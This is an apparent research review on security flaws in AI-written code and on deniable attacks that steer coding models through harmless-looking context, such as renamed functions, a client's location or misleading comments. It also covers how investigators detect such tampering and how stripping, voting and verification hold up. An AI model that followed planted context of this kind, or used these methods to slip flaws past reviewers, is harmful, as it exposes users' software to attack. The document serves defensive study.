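Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, gave six models 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, with specifications that never mentioned security. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes one of the models. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports Ilya Kabanov's test of 200 tasks. The security company Checkmarx paid for that test but says it didn't influence the design or conclusions. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, used 186 requests for features that human programmers had originally implemented with a vulnerability. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) ran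 Claude Code five times on each of 48 tasks.

| Test | Models | Working code | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and four others | 73.6–91.3% | 16.4–25.1% |
| Lagonsin, July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models | 83–95% | 24–36% |
| Zhao and colleagues, December 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57% | 11.8% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

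Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in the first test, 25.1%, and the lowest rate of working code. About two thirds of its working programs were insecure, compared with 8% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the last test.

The choice of tasks probably explains most of this difference. Wu and colleagues favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, and every task had the model write code where a programmer had once made a serious mistake. Their results show how often models repeat such mistakes, not how much everyday AI-written code is vulnerable. Veracode, which sells security tools, found that 56% of AI-written code passed its security tests, a figure between these extremes (Constantin, 2026, *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*).

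Flaw rates seem to be lower in code that people have put to use, perhaps because they reject or correct some of what models write. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, scanned 7,703 public files that developers had credited to AI tools, mostly ChatGPT, and found weaknesses in 12.1% of them. They collected the files in February 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

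*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written code from up to the end of 2025 with older human code from the same projects. A scanner raised 0.514 high-risk alerts per 1,000 lines of AI-written code and 0.520 for human code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reversed Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones. A flaw in AI-written code is therefore no more suspicious than one in human code. However, scanners miss many subtle flaws, and developers don't reverse commits for flaws they haven't noticed.

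The baseline rate also depends on the product. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports likely passwords or keys written directly into the code in 3.3% of Claude Code's pull requests, 0.5% of Codex's and 2.2% of those by people. An investigator who used Codex's rate as the baseline for Claude Code would see a more than sixfold increase even if nothing unusual had happened.

*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) finds near-identical insecure templates in unrelated projects and suggests that they came from shared models. If an attacker causes such a flaw, the victim can find the same flaw in projects that nobody attacked.

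Well-meant context can add flaws too. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 web applications from plain instructions, and the same 100 again with an added paragraph of security requirements. With the paragraph, scanners reported about a third fewer problems. But the applications also relied on roughly twice as many outside packages, which led to more high-severity warnings about vulnerable packages. An investigator who saw only those extra warnings might mistake the paragraph for sabotage.

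The scanners reported 6,721 problems in the 400 applications, or about 17 per application, and Andročec didn't confirm that any of them was exploitable. A flaw introduced by an attacker could easily go unnoticed in a list that long.

### Two human precedents

People have planted flaws in shared software without the help of a model. To test whether reviewers would notice, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent the developers of the Linux operating system small fixes that also introduced vulnerabilities. These "hypocrite commits" caused a scandal in 2021. The vulnerabilities resembled mistakes that honest programmers make, and the researchers themselves revealed the intent behind them in a paper.

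After that, the Linux developers no longer trusted the university's other work. *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026) notes that Linux's leaders decided to reverse all the patches the university had submitted. Deniable flaws can therefore harm honest contributors by bringing them under suspicion too.

The second case is XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer. In February 2024 this person added a backdoor in the older sense of the word, hidden code that let anyone with a certain private key run commands on affected machines. The developer Andres Freund discovered it in March, after noticing that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual.

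The code Freund found was clearly deliberate, because Jia Tan had disguised parts of it as test files and it worked only for the holder of one secret key. A missing line-break check has no such features and doesn't slow anything down. Flaws caused by innocuous context would therefore resemble the hypocrite commits much more than the XZ backdoor.

The Minnesota researchers and Jia Tan wrote their flaws themselves and knew exactly what they would get, while an attacker who changes the context depends on what the model does with it. But that attacker is harder to trace. The XZ project's history showed which account had submitted the backdoor, so investigators could examine everything else that account had done. If a renamed function causes the flaw, the flaw is recorded under the name of the colleague whose assistant wrote it. The attacker appears only as the author of a harmless change elsewhere,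 which nobody has an obvious reason to examine.

### What a flaw says about intent

Suppose an investigator has one flawed program and wants to know whether someone tampered with the model's context. By Bayes' rule, the flaw changes the odds of tampering as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(flaw | tampering) / P(flaw | no tampering)

CrowdStrike's rates for DeepSeek-R1, for example, are 19% at baseline and 27.2% with the suspect context. At these rates, one flaw multiplies the odds by 0.272 / 0.19 = 1.43. If the investigator started with a 1% suspicion, or odds of 1 to 99, the odds become 1.43 to 99, a probability of about 1.4%.

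This calculation applies only if the investigator doesn't know whether the suspect text was in the context. If the investigator knows that it was, the flaw is not evidence of intent, because the text has the same effect whether someone put it there on purpose or by chance. CrowdStrike had the model and tens of thousands of its answers, and still wrote that it lacked the information to assess why the code varied in security.

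More outputs help, but the sound ones count as evidence against tampering. Each sound output multiplies the odds by 0.728 / 0.81, or about 0.90. If 27 of 100 programs are flawed, the odds change by a factor of

(0.272 / 0.19)²⁷ × (0.728 / 0.81)⁷³ ≈ 6.7

and the 1% suspicion becomes about 6%. At these rates, it would take around 230 outputs on average to raise a 1% suspicion to even odds.

### Running the task again

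An investigator who has the logged context can run the task again with and without the suspect text instead of waiting for more outputs. If the true flaw rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For 19% and 27.2%, n is about 410. The table applies both calculations to other experiments.

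| Suspect context and comparison | Flaw rates | A 1% suspicion after one flaw | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system in Tibet, against no client (DeepSeek-R1) | 19% and 27.2% | 1.4% | 410 |
| Control system in Tibet, against one with no location (DeepSeek-R1) | 22.8% and 27.2% | 1.2% | 1,500 |
| Names chosen to cause a flaw, against neutral names (Qwen 3.5) | 6.6% and 31.1% | 4.5% | 36 |
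| Insecure code nearby, against secure code (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 9% and 58% | 6.1% | 11 |

Even several hundred runs are feasible. Andročec's 400 applications took 27.8 hours of agent time, so 820 similar applications would take about 57 hours. Recreating the original conditions may be harder. Claude Code went through ten releases while Andročec was generating the applications, and a company may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone investigates.

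The investigator also has to know which text to remove. Testing many pieces of context will produce some false alarms, so positive results need a second test on fresh runs. The rates in the table are averages over many tasks, and the effect on the task under investigation could be much larger or absent.

These runs mainly show cause, but they can also be evidence of intent if the effect is rare enough. In experiments by Štorek and colleagues, about one renaming in 12,000 led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a vulnerability. Suppose that one renaming in a million is malicious, that malicious renamings always cause a vulnerability, and that innocent ones do so at the rate in those experiments. A renaming found to cause a vulnerability then has about a 1.2% chance of being malicious. That is far from proof, but it would justify looking into who made the change and what else they had done. The investigator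 should first try other names in the same place, because if many of them have the same effect, an innocent choice of name could easily have caused the vulnerability.

The attacker still can't count on any one output being flawed. If outputs are independent and the baseline rate is 19%, an attacker who does nothing has a 90% chance of finding at least one flawed program among 11. With the suspect context, the attacker needs 8 programs for the same chance, three fewer. A stronger effect would help the attacker more, but an investigator with the log could demonstrate it in a few dozen runs.

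## Tests of removing or separating context

After a flaw appears, an investigator can remove a suspect passage to see whether it caused the flaw. A developer could remove passages before the model starts work, without knowing whether anyone has tampered with them. A milder remedy is to leave the text in place and try to make the model ignore it.

### Telling or training a model to ignore text

The mildest remedy is to add an instruction, like the one that partly restored accuracy in the 2023 experiment by Shi and colleagues. In NoisyBench, Lee and colleagues tried a more elaborate prompt meant to help models find and use the relevant passages in a large collection of text.

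They also trained three open models in three ways. The first was fine-tuning on worked examples that contained distractors. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and gets a reward for right ones. The third was reinforcement learning with an extra reward whenever the model quoted or paraphrased the useful passage while reasoning. A second model checked this against a reference. The table shows harmonic means over the 11 datasets.

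| Model and added text | No remedy | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reward for right answers | Reward for useful passages too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| The same, random conversations | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| The same, near-matches | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
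| The same, random conversations | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| The same, near-matches | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| The same, random conversations | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| The same, near-matches | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The study reports 55.5 for Qwen3-4B with random documents, but the harmonic mean of the 11 scores in that row is 44.7. The improvement is therefore 25%, not the published 55%.

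The prompt lowered all three models' scores when the added text was random conversations. It raised all three scores when the text was near-matches, but only the DeepSeek model gained more than a point. Fine-tuning lowered the harmonic mean in eight of the nine rows, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models forgetting earlier skills. The harmonic mean is misleading in one of those rows, the DeepSeek model with random documents. Fine-tuning raised that model's ordinary average from 36.2 to 41.3, but its harmonic mean fell because its score on the retail customer service test dropped from 1.7 to 1.1.

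Rewarding useful passages gave the best result in every row of the results table, but much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. Adding this reward scored 1.6 to 6.6 points higher than rewarding right answers alone on the two smaller models, and 0.2 to 2.1 points higher on the largest. Lee and colleagues say the method also improved accuracy on clean tasks, so part of the gain probably comes from greater general ability rather than resistance to distractors.

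The training also didn't restore full accuracy. The DeepSeek model scored 32.4 with nothing added to the tasks, and no more than 26.5 with noise after the best training. The same comparison isn't possible for the Qwen models, because their untrained scores differ from those in the main NoisyBench results. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this remedy, which rules out most customers of commercial models.

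Lee and colleagues also tested three methods of *context engineering*, in which a model repeatedly revises the prompt or builds up notes for later tasks. These methods barely helped, even when Gemini 3 did the revising. They often left some of the noise in place and sometimes discarded information that the task needed. The model that cleans the context also has to read the noise, so it can make the same mistakes as the model doing the task.

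### Rewriting the input

An earlier method rewrote each input separately. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had Llama 2 70B do every task in two steps. If x is the original input, x′ the rewritten one and y the answer, the steps are:

1. x → x′, where the model copies out only the relevant or unbiased parts of x
2. x′ → y, where the model answers without seeing x

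Rewriting the prompt raised accuracy from 62.8% to 80.3% on 200 factual questions in which the user also gave an opinion about the answer. Accuracy on the same questions without the opinions was 82.0%, so rewriting recovered about nine tenths of the loss. On school maths problems containing an irrelevant sentence on the same topic, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%.

Rewriting also removed some helpful text. When the user's opinion named the right answer, Llama did better with the opinion than without it, and rewriting removed that benefit. Weston and Sukhbaatar also warn that a model may delete something important by wrongly treating it as irrelevant. They tried keeping the original text with the rewritten version, which prevents this loss but lets the irrelevant text influence the answer again.

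An opinion or a stray sentence is fairly easy to pick out, but a harmful name in a relevant file is harder because a faithful rewrite will usually keep it. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports a case from April in which Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when turning deliberately scrambled code back into readable code.

### Deleting comments and descriptions

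Deleting a whole category of text avoids having to judge each passage. When Alexopoulos and colleagues tested AI code review, misleading descriptions led the AI reviewers to approve flawed changes. Removing descriptions, commit messages and comments restored detection in all the cases where that text had caused the approval. This works because a reviewer can look for a vulnerability in the code without reading what the contributor wrote about it.

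Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, tested four AI vulnerability detectors and found that telling them to distrust code comments helped little. A separate first pass on code without comments helped some of them, and filtering out comments that a model couldn't verify from the code worked best. Wu and Nita-Rotaru rejected deleting every comment because earlier research had found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities.

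Leaving out unrelated context could also block some harmful renamings. In the main experiments in *XOXO*, the attacker's change was in unrelated functions, so an assistant that left those functions out would have removed the change too. In the GitHub Copilot demonstration, the assistant would have had less reason to leave out the database variable, because the task was to write a database search.

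Štorek and colleagues found that some of the assistants they surveyed let developers add files or folders to the context but not exclude anything the assistant had gathered automatically. They also considered asking developers to approve the context before each request, but judged this an unreasonable burden.

Stripping has two further weaknesses that none of these studies measured. An attacker who can copy the victim's setup can also copy the stripping step, then search for harmful changes to the text that remains. And when a model is almost equally likely to produce two outputs, removing text can lead it to produce the worse one, just as adding text can. Stripping should help on average if the deleted text is useless, but it will probably make some individual outputs worse.

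### What names are worth to a model

The surest protection against renaming is to replace every name the project has defined with a numbered placeholder, such as var1, before the model reads the code. Suppose c is the original file, c′ is the same file after an attacker's renaming, and N is the replacement step. If the files differ only in names, and N numbers them in order of appearance, then

N(c) = N(c′), and therefore p(y | N(c)) = p(y | N(c′))

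The model receives the same text either way, so the renaming can't affect its output, no matter how long the search runs. N would also have to handle comments that mention the old names.

The drawback of removing names is that the model loses any information they carried. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) measured this in *When Names Disappear* by having four models summarise code with and without its original names. The code came from ordinary classes (groups of related functions and data) and solutions to programming competition problems. GPT-4o graded the summaries out of 100.

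| Model | Classes, original names | Classes, names removed | Competition code, original names | Competition code, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

In one example, GPT-4o recognised a program as the game Minesweeper when it could see the names in the code. Without them, it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and never mentioned a game. Removing names hurt results much less on competition code, because its names carry little meaning. Their median length was about two characters, compared with eight in the classes.

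Le and colleagues also had models predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on the names in its code. Accuracy still fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on the classes and from 85.4% to 71.2% on the competition code. The researchers suggest that familiar names help models recall similar programs from training. If so, some of the lost accuracy came from recall rather than from understanding the code, but a user would still notice the difference.

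Removing names from code can also help. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), models had to recognise which algorithm a piece of code used. With random names, they found 4 to 5 percentage points fewer of the real examples, but a larger share of their identifications were right. Random names may have improved this share by replacing misleading ones, such as "sort" on a function that uses a different sorting method.

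Neither study had models write new code for a project. Missing names would probably harm that work more, because the assistant has to choose which existing functions to call and may have only their names to judge by. No published test appears to measure how much worse the code would be, or how many security flaws the placeholders would prevent.

Details about the client raise the same problem. A program that controls a pump may work the same way in any country, so a developer could leave the location out of the prompt. In CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, that would have avoided at most the 4.4 points that mentioning Tibet added. But a prompt for a payment system has to include the country, which determines the currency and tax rules, and a website for a Uyghur community centre has to identify the centre.

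### What context files are worth

Removing some context may do little harm. Many projects include a file of guidance for coding agents, often called AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how these files affect agents' work. They gave agents 300 established tasks from well-known projects and 138 new ones from 12 smaller projects whose developers had written such files. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 coding model.

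| Context file, compared with none | Tasks | Average change in success | p-value | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 300 established | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Written by a model | 138 new | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | 138 new | +2.4% | 0.21 | also higher |

Files written by a model brought no detectable benefit, so a team could delete them to save money and remove one place where an attacker could put text. Files written by developers did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), but their 2.4% gain over no file was not significant (p = 0.21). That result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 1% to a gain of about 6%, so the developers' files may still be worth having.

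Success here meant passing tests, which can miss part of what the files are for. Agents followed the files' instructions well, and Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping instructions about unusual conventions that an agent couldn't learn elsewhere. If such an instruction concerns security, removing the file could cause the kind of flaw that stripping is meant to prevent. Findings also conflict on how the files affect time and token use. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites research on Codex agents in which the files reduced both.

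### Keeping sources apart

Another option is to keep all the text but process each source separately. An assistant might treat files from long-standing colleagues differently from those of a new contributor. Štorek and colleagues call this promising but think it needs major advances in understanding how models work internally, because nobody can yet reliably tell how much each source affected an output.

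Coding tools already separate context in a limited way, using role labels to distinguish the user's words from the output of tools. In October, Dabirsiaghi (2026) found in *Compaction Laundering* that five of the nine open-source coding tools tested lose these labels when they summarise a long conversation.

Role labels would do little against a renamed function even if every tool kept them, because they don't show who wrote a file. An assistant could look up the author in the project's version history and pass that information to the model, but the model would have to use it sensibly. *LaunderBench* (November 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell first-hand reports from relayed ones when given the chain of sources. Some did so perfectly, while others treated relayed reports as first-hand. A model that knows who wrote a harmless-looking function may still not know that the function's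 name will affect the model's work.

### Recording where text came from

Provenance tracking could give investigators the log they would need to find the cause of a flaw, though it doesn't prevent the flaw. Some versions also record which pieces of context the model used. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a June 2026 survey, lists what an agent could record, including its instructions, retrieved documents, tool outputs, memory and messages from other agents. It argues that records should connect the evidence for a claim with the steps the agent took, since many systems record only one of these.

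Štorek and colleagues worried that storing all this would cost too much. *LMLineage* (2026), a proposal from November, reduces storage by recording each passage's position and length instead of copying it. It gives every sentence an agent writes one or more labels, each listing the type of source (such as a web page, a tool result or the model itself), the specific page or file, and a confidence score. The labels stay with the text when the agent reuses it in later turns.

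A confidence score is only an estimate, so *TRACER* (2026) proposes that an agent support each sentence in its answer with a quotation from tool output, which a program can check character for character. This would expose an invented source, but it wouldn't show that the quoted passage led the model to write the sentence, because the model could choose a suitable quotation afterwards.

Both proposals attach sources to what a model writes, so they can't label a line-break check that the model left out. The labels on the rest of the function might correctly cite the user's request and omit the renamed function. A complete log of the input would still include the renamed function, but wouldn't distinguish it from the rest of the input.

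## Tests of independent checks and ensembles

A developer who can't tell which text is harmful can leave the context alone and examine the results. They can generate several answers and take a vote, or have the model answer from separate parts of the context and combine the answers. They can also check the finished work with tests, program analysis or another model.

### Voting

Suppose a model writes the same function three times, and each version has a probability p of lacking one particular check. The developer runs all three versions side by side and uses the result that at least two of them give. If two versions reject a malicious input, the system rejects it even though the other version would have let it through. When the versions are independent, the chance that two or more lack the check is

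3p²(1 − p) + p³

The table applies this to CrowdStrike's two rates for DeepSeek-R1, treating every flaw as the same missing check. The last row uses the equivalent formula for five versions.

| Versions | No client | Control system in Tibet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19% | 27.2% | 1.43 |
| Majority of three | 9.5% | 18.2% | 1.92 |
| Majority of five | 5.1% | 12.8% | 2.53 |

Using three versions halves the rate of flawed functions without the suspect context but cuts the rate with it by only a third, so the ratio between the two rates grows. Users get fewer flawed functions either way, but the suspect context still adds about the same number (8.7 per hundred, up from 8.2). The larger ratio helps an investigator, because each flawed function found now multiplies the odds of tampering by 1.92.

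Majority voting makes a flaw more common if more than half of the versions have it. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the known vulnerability in 58% of runs when similar code in the project was insecure, so a majority of three independent runs would contain it about 62% of the time.

Versions generated from the same context aren't independent. If a renaming makes a model omit a check once at temperature zero, the model will probably omit it in all three versions, so the vote won't correct the omission.

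### Separate answers from separate sources

One remedy is to limit a harmful passage to only some of the runs. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Its method, RobustRAG, divides the retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately. In one version, a program then counts how many answers contain each keyword and keeps the common ones. The model writes the final answer from those keywords without seeing the passages again.

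An attacker who controls k passages can change at most k of the separate answers. In a simple vote, if h of the unaffected answers are right and a of them share the same wrong answer, the right answer still wins whenever

h > a + k

For some questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the final answer would stay right whatever the attacker wrote, mostly assuming one bad passage in ten. They could prove this for 38% of a set of questions about the news. Without an attack, the system answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for an ordinary system.

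The proof covers innocuous text as well as obvious lies because it doesn't depend on recognising the bad passage. But it requires useful passages to outnumber malicious ones. That may be true of news reported by several websites, but a software project usually defines a function in only one file, and a model may need several files together to write anything sensible. Isolation also can't help with a client's name in the system prompt, because every run would receive it. Xiang and colleagues tested question answering and biographies, not code, and their models (two with 7 billion parameters and GPT-3.5) are obsolete.

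### Models that make the same mistakes

Runs can also fail together because the models have the same weaknesses. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. They calculated how much of the benefit of independent voting remained in practice:

share of benefit = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of one program) / (reliability expected with independence − average reliability of one program)

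With three programs, voting achieved 0.43 of the error reduction expected if failures were independent, and 0.27 when one model wrote all three. If 0.27 also applied to the DeepSeek-R1 example, voting would lower the 27.2% rate to 24.8%, rather than the 18.2% expected with independent failures. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference. Failures coincided even more on edge cases, so voting is likely to help less with omitted checks, which usually matter only for unusual inputs.

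*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion. Five coding agents, running models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, wrote 69 versions of a missile-defence program, and 48 passed an initial test. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one version to 131 for a group of three.

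However, one very bad version caused more than half of all the failures. Without it, a single version would have averaged about 173 failures. The share of systems with any failure is a better guide to the risk of a hidden flaw, and it fell only from 44% to 32%. Many versions shared the same geometrical mistake, even across agents and programming languages. A few left out a check on whether a rule applied.

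Choosing models from different companies doesn't eliminate shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because good models would agree on a right answer that the key marked wrong.

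Panels of reviewers have the same weakness. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth roughly this many independent ones:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With a correlation of φ = 0.391 between judges' errors, nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Questions about code usually have more definite answers, so the correlation could be different there.

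A majority vote can discard a correct answer that one of the models gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

The security tests by Wu and colleagues show the same pattern. At least one of their six models wrote a working and secure program for 198 of the 450 tasks, but all six did so for only 19. The published counts imply that four or more models succeeded on at most 101 tasks, fewer than the 113 that Claude Fable 5 solved. A reliable way to recognise the secure program would therefore help much more than a majority vote, but it could not help on the other 252 tasks, where no model wrote a program that was both working and secure.

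### Checking claims separately

Liu and Gao found that false assurances about code made AI reviewers miss vulnerabilities, and tested ways to prevent this. The best change to the instructions was to present each assurance as a claim that the model should verify. On 83 functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On 66 new functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). Liu and Gao had chosen this remedy because it performed best of four on the original functions, which probably exaggerated its effect there.

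Checking the claims in a separate call worked better. The model first compared each claim with the code, then reviewed the function in a second call, with the refuted claims marked as contradicted by the code. Liu and Gao fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran the test once, on 300 unseen pairs of functions. With false assurances, accuracy rose from 54% to 66% (p = 0.002), and the extra step did no harm when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the rise from 78% to 84% wasn't significant (p = 0.13).

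With true notes and no verification, deepseek-chat was right on only about 60% of the same functions, so verification did more than cancel the effect of the false assurances. This makes sense because telling a reviewer that a claimed check doesn't exist is almost the same as pointing out the vulnerability. But the method only works when there is a claim to refute, and a renamed function or a client's location isn't a claim about whether the code is safe.

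### Looking for a check that isn't there

Functional tests mostly give a program valid inputs, so a program that wrongly accepts invalid ones can pass every test. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes programs that reassemble a network message from fragments and should reject fragments that overlap. Three programs by the model Kimi 2.6 passed every public test but never checked for overlap, although the task notes included the rule. Of the 25 attacks on them with a clear outcome, 22 succeeded. Three other programs by Kimi included the check, and only 2 of 27 attacks on those succeeded.

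A security test deliberately attacks the program, so it can catch a check missing from the code if someone thinks of the right attack, which the code's author may not. In one task by Wu and colleagues, Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks of its own work and passed all 14 hidden functional tests, but failed all four security tests. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* therefore has a separate agent, which never sees the code, write the tests before any code exists. However, this agent tests for only one type of weakness per task, so others can go unnoticed.

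The tests also need checking. Wu and colleagues rejected many existing security tests because the tests inspected the program's text, so a program could sometimes pass by including the right comment. The replacement tests attacked the running program, and had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the repaired one.

Static analysis checks parts of a program that no test reaches, and it gives the same result every time. It works well for finding flaws in which untrusted input flows into a dangerous operation. One flaw in *XOXO* is of this kind, because the user's text goes into a response header without a check for line breaks. An analyser with a suitable rule could find it.

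A missing permission check has no such flow. In *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) give the example of a function that returns an invoice to any logged-in user who supplies its number. The function is flawed if invoices are private and correct if everyone may read them, and no general rule can settle which is true. The researchers tested several tools on 30 published flaws of this kind.

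| Tool | Flaws found |
|---|---|
| CodeQL and Semgrep, two static analysers | 0 of 30 |
| An AI agent told to audit the whole project | 3 of 30 |
| ABSENTIA, which has the same model examine each route separately | 19 of 30 |

ABSENTIA first lists an application's routes (the addresses where it accepts requests), then works out what each route should guarantee. It still reported two of the 19 flaws after the developers had fixed them. Another model confirmed about 51% of ABSENTIA's reports, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample.

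Other detectors infer the missing rule from similar code, an approach that *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) also uses. If every other function that returns an invoice checks the owner, the one that doesn't is suspicious. This can't work if the rest of the project lacks the check too.

An analyser can also get the overall share of secure programs nearly right while misjudging many individual programs. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), human reviewers found 61% of 1,080 programs written by language models to be secure. Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but only 65% of its individual verdicts were right. CodeQL was right 61% of the time, no better than calling every program secure.

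*Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (Sabir, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most favourable results for ensembles. Several older models combined with static analysis produced up to 47.3% more secure code than a single model. However, in the main experiments, CodeQL both filtered the programs and graded them. This weakens the result, which may mainly show that CodeQL can remove the flaws it detects.

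### What the checks cost

The simplest measure is to ask for secure code. When Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence request to each task, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points. The table compares this measure with the others.

| Measure | Work for models | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
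| A request for secure code | One more sentence to read | None |
| Majority of three | Three programs instead of one | Maintaining three programs |
| Separate claim verification | Two calls per review instead of one | None |
| Semgrep | None | About 213 alerts per project in the test by Duarte and colleagues |
| ABSENTIA | A review of every route (220 in the median project) | About 77 reports per project, roughly half of them wrong |

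Repeating an expensive check may add little. On eight of the smaller projects, one run of ABSENTIA found 68% of the flaws on average, and five runs together found 75%.

No published study appears to have measured whether any of these checks reduces the number of security flaws that a renamed function or a client's name causes, so a company that relies on them would have to test this itself.

### Testing a context on one's own tasks

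A company can measure the effect of a suspect text by running the same tasks with and without it. It should keep the model version, settings and request the same, and either remove the text or replace it with neutral text of similar length. Whoever grades the programs shouldn't know which context produced them. The company should also run the tasks twice with the original context, to see how many results change by chance.

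In an invented example, a company does this with 200 tasks.

| | Sound without the text | Flawed without the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sound with the text | 138 | 8 |
| Flawed with the text | 24 | 30 |

The flaw rate is 27% with the text and 19% without it. By McNemar's test, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 8 among the 32 changed results would occur by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). If the company treated the runs as two unrelated groups of 200, the same rates would give p ≈ 0.06. Pairing helps because both conditions use the same tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

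The company should also count how many individual results change, because newly correct results can offset newly wrong ones in the average, as they did with irrelevant text. If many more results change than between the two runs of the original context, the text affects the work.

An average over 200 tasks could miss the effect of a text that an attacker chose in order to spoil just one task. If a task involves a function that protects passwords or payments, the company should repeat that task many times in both conditions. At temperature zero, it would also have to vary the other files slightly between runs.
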